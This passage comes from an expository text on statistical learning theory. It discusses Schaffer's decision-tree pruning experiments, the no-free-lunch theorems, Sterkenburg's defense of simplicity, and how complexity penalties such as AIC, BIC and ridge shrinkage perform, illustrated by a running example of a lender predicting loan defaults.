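| Parity | 10% | 5 | 0 | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| Parity | 25% | 17 | 0 | 57.5% | 50.6% |
| Random rules | 25% | 13 | 1 | 60.9% | 55.4% |

Parity is true when an odd number of the five attributes are true, and only a full tree with 32 leaves can express it. For the last row, Schaffer drew a new rule for each trial at random from all rules on five attributes.

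For parity and the random rules, more label noise made the programs disagree more often, and the unpruned tree was usually better, even though people often justify pruning as protection against noisy labels.

Schaffer also proved that, for the random rules, any pruning that changes a prediction lowers expected accuracy. If all rules are equally likely, the true label of each attribute profile is an independent coin toss, so the cases with one profile provide no information about any other profile. The best prediction for the profiles in a leaf is then the majority label of the training cases that reached it, which is what the unpruned tree predicts. The proof holds for any number of attributes and any amount of data.

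This counts against a simple version of the search explanation as much as against the complexity explanation. The unpruned tree comes from a long search and has a badly inflated training score, but it is still the better predictor. The proof covers every method that starts from a fitted tree and sometimes prunes it, including Jensen's Bonferroni pruning. Schaffer makes the general point that reducing uncertainty about how a model will perform, as a significance test does, is a different aim from making it perform as well as possible.

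Whether a target is simple depends on the attributes used to describe it. Schaffer defined new attributes B₁ to B₅, where Bᵢ is true when an odd number of A₁ to Aᵢ are true. Parity is then B₅, and pruning would help with it as much as it helped with A₁. When he recoded the attributes at random in each trial, the target A₁ became complicated, and the unpruned tree did better than the pruned one in all seven trials where they differed.

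When noise flipped each attribute value independently 20% of the time, along with 20% of the labels, pruning was better in 14 of 20 trials even for random rules. Splitting the data on an unreliable attribute separates borrowers poorly and leaves fewer cases in each branch.

Pruning did modest harm in these experiments. Over all 25 trials, pruned trees were about 1 to 5 percentage points less accurate than unpruned trees on parity and the random rules. With so few cases, a loss of this size is compatible with the guarantee for held-out data. Schaffer says pruning has often worked in practice because of the problems people chose. He also reports that in his later work, pruning reduced accuracy on some real datasets from a standard repository.

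### No free lunch, and the replies

Schaffer's proof is close to the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which he and David Wolpert developed in the 1990s. Every learning program does equally well on cases it hasn't seen, and no better than guessing, when its performance is averaged over all possible rules with equal weight. Domingos used these theorems to argue against the disputed razor, because for every problem where the simpler of two models is more accurate, there is another where the more complex one is.

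The argument is sound, but it rules out any universal recipe, including one based on counting comparisons. It also gives equal weight to problems that nobody would try to learn. With ten yes-or-no facts, at most about one possible rule in 10^299 fits into a three-level tree, and nearly all the rest have no pattern for a program to find. A lender who collects ten facts about borrowers already believes that default follows some pattern.

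Sterkenburg gives a different reply, based on earlier work with Peter Grünwald. A procedure such as "return the hypothesis in the class with the lowest training error" has two inputs, the data and the class. The theorems show that no fixed choice of class works everywhere, but they don't undermine the guarantee that the procedure will probably come close to the best hypothesis in any sufficiently simple class the lender supplies.

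Sterkenburg's defense of simplicity starts from that guarantee, which is stronger for a class with a lower Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. The lender should therefore express what it already knows about borrowers in the simplest class that knowledge allows. Sterkenburg calls this a means-ends argument because he recommends simplicity as a means to a guarantee, without claiming that the world is simple.

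The clause about existing knowledge matters because without it, the advice would be to pick a class containing a single rule, which has a perfect guarantee but leaves nothing to learn. Sterkenburg accepts that a lender may know too little to justify any class small enough for a useful guarantee. The lender can then rank several classes in advance and add a larger allowance for the richer ones, a method called *structural risk minimization*. The allowance is a complexity penalty, and the ranking now serves as the prior knowledge. The guarantee is weaker, and the experiments with 100 switches show that a cautious allowance can lead to very bad choices.

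Keinath-Esmail and Louis support their practical case for starting with short hypotheses by citing Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt's 1990 result that, for many kinds of class, every efficiently learnable class has an Occam algorithm. Keinath-Esmail and Louis add that the result doesn't show that an Occam algorithm is better than other methods for the same class.

In 1999 Domingos proposed using knowledge of the subject to forbid hypotheses that make no sense, instead of penalizing long ones. Suppose the lender has five warning signs and is sure that an extra warning sign never makes a borrower safer. There are about 4.3 billion rules on five yes-or-no facts, but only 7,581 of them satisfy that constraint. On 1,000 loans, the constraint reduces the finite-class margin from 0.112 to 0.077. It permits some rules that need large trees and excludes some short ones, such as "default if there is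 no missed payment". If the lender is right about the warning signs, the constraint reduces the search without excluding the best rule, whereas a limit on length might exclude it.

### Two kinds of parsimony in science

Scientists use "simple" to mean different things, and penalizing complexity in one sense may not limit it in another. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes parsimony by *components*, which means having few causes, variables or mechanisms, from parsimony by *constraints*, which means being able to fit few patterns of data. Adding an adjustable component, such as a predictor in a regression, reduces both kinds of parsimony. But quantum electrodynamics has many components and still makes extremely precise predictions, so it is parsimonious only by constraints.

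The same distinction applies to the lender's trees with 2 and 200 leaves. A penalty on leaves can correct for overfitting when the program sets the trees' predictions from the data. If the program instead chooses from a list of trees whose predictions are already set, the penalty would lower the scores of large trees for reasons unrelated to overfitting.

Dubova and colleagues argue that constraints help prediction when they rest on reliable assumptions and hurt when they don't. If most drugs have no effect, it is sensible to start by assuming that an untested drug has none. But aspirin is known to act on the body in several ways, so a model that assumes it has no side effects will probably predict worse than one that allows for some. They see little evidence that complex models predict criminal reoffending better than models with a few important variables. In psychology, models that leave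 out the time, place and population of a study often fail in other settings.

The review also describes a way to get a simple model without requiring simplicity at the start. Researchers first fit a complex model, then compress what it has learned into a smaller one. Psychologists did this with about 40 million human decisions about moral dilemmas, using a large machine learning model to find what a more readable theory was missing. In some cases the compressed model is as accurate as the large one and better than a small model trained directly on the data, though the review doesn't measure how often this works. Simplicity here makes a good model easier to understand, which is a use Domingos accepts.

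### Few strong effects or many weak ones

The regression with 1,000 uncorrelated predictors and 1,000 cases shows how much the best penalty depends on the problem. The next table gives the expected error on new outcomes at the same inputs, with a noise variance of 1. A strong effect is six times the standard error of its estimated coefficient, and a weak one is twice the standard error.

| Rule for choosing predictors | No real effects | 5 strong effects | 1,000 weak effects |
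|---|---|---|---|
| Use none | 1.00 | 1.18 | 5.00 |
| Charge 13.8 each (risk inflation criterion) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 5.03 |
| Charge 6.9 each (BIC) | 1.07 | 1.08 | 4.41 |
| Charge 2 each (AIC) | 1.57 | 1.57 | 2.64 |
| Use all | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Use all, but shrink every coefficient by a fifth | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.80 |

A penalty based on the number of candidate predictors helps greatly when a few predictors matter and the rest are noise. When every predictor matters a little, the same penalty does worse than using no predictors, because it selects only the few whose estimates are most exaggerated by chance. Using all the predictors is much better in that case, and shrinking their coefficients, as ridge regression does, is better still. Shrinkage is also a complexity penalty, but it reflects a belief that effects are small rather than the belief behind a per-predictor penalty, that they are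 rare.

A penalty on size does nothing when the candidates are equally large. If the lender compares sixty trees with seven questions each, a penalty per question adds the same amount to all sixty scores. The program returns the same tree, and the training error understates that tree's true error as much as before. The lender needs either a correction for multiple comparisons or some held-out loans to find out how good the tree is. A penalty also changes little when one candidate is far ahead of the rest, since any reasonable penalty leaves it in first place.

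If the lender doesn't know whether effects are rare or small, it can use held-out data to choose between penalties. This widens the margin of error only slightly, because there are few penalties to compare. On 500 held-out loans, the finite-class margin is 0.055 for one rule fixed in advance and 0.068 for the best of five rules, each fitted with a different penalty. The margin doesn't depend on how many trees were searched on the training data to find each rule.
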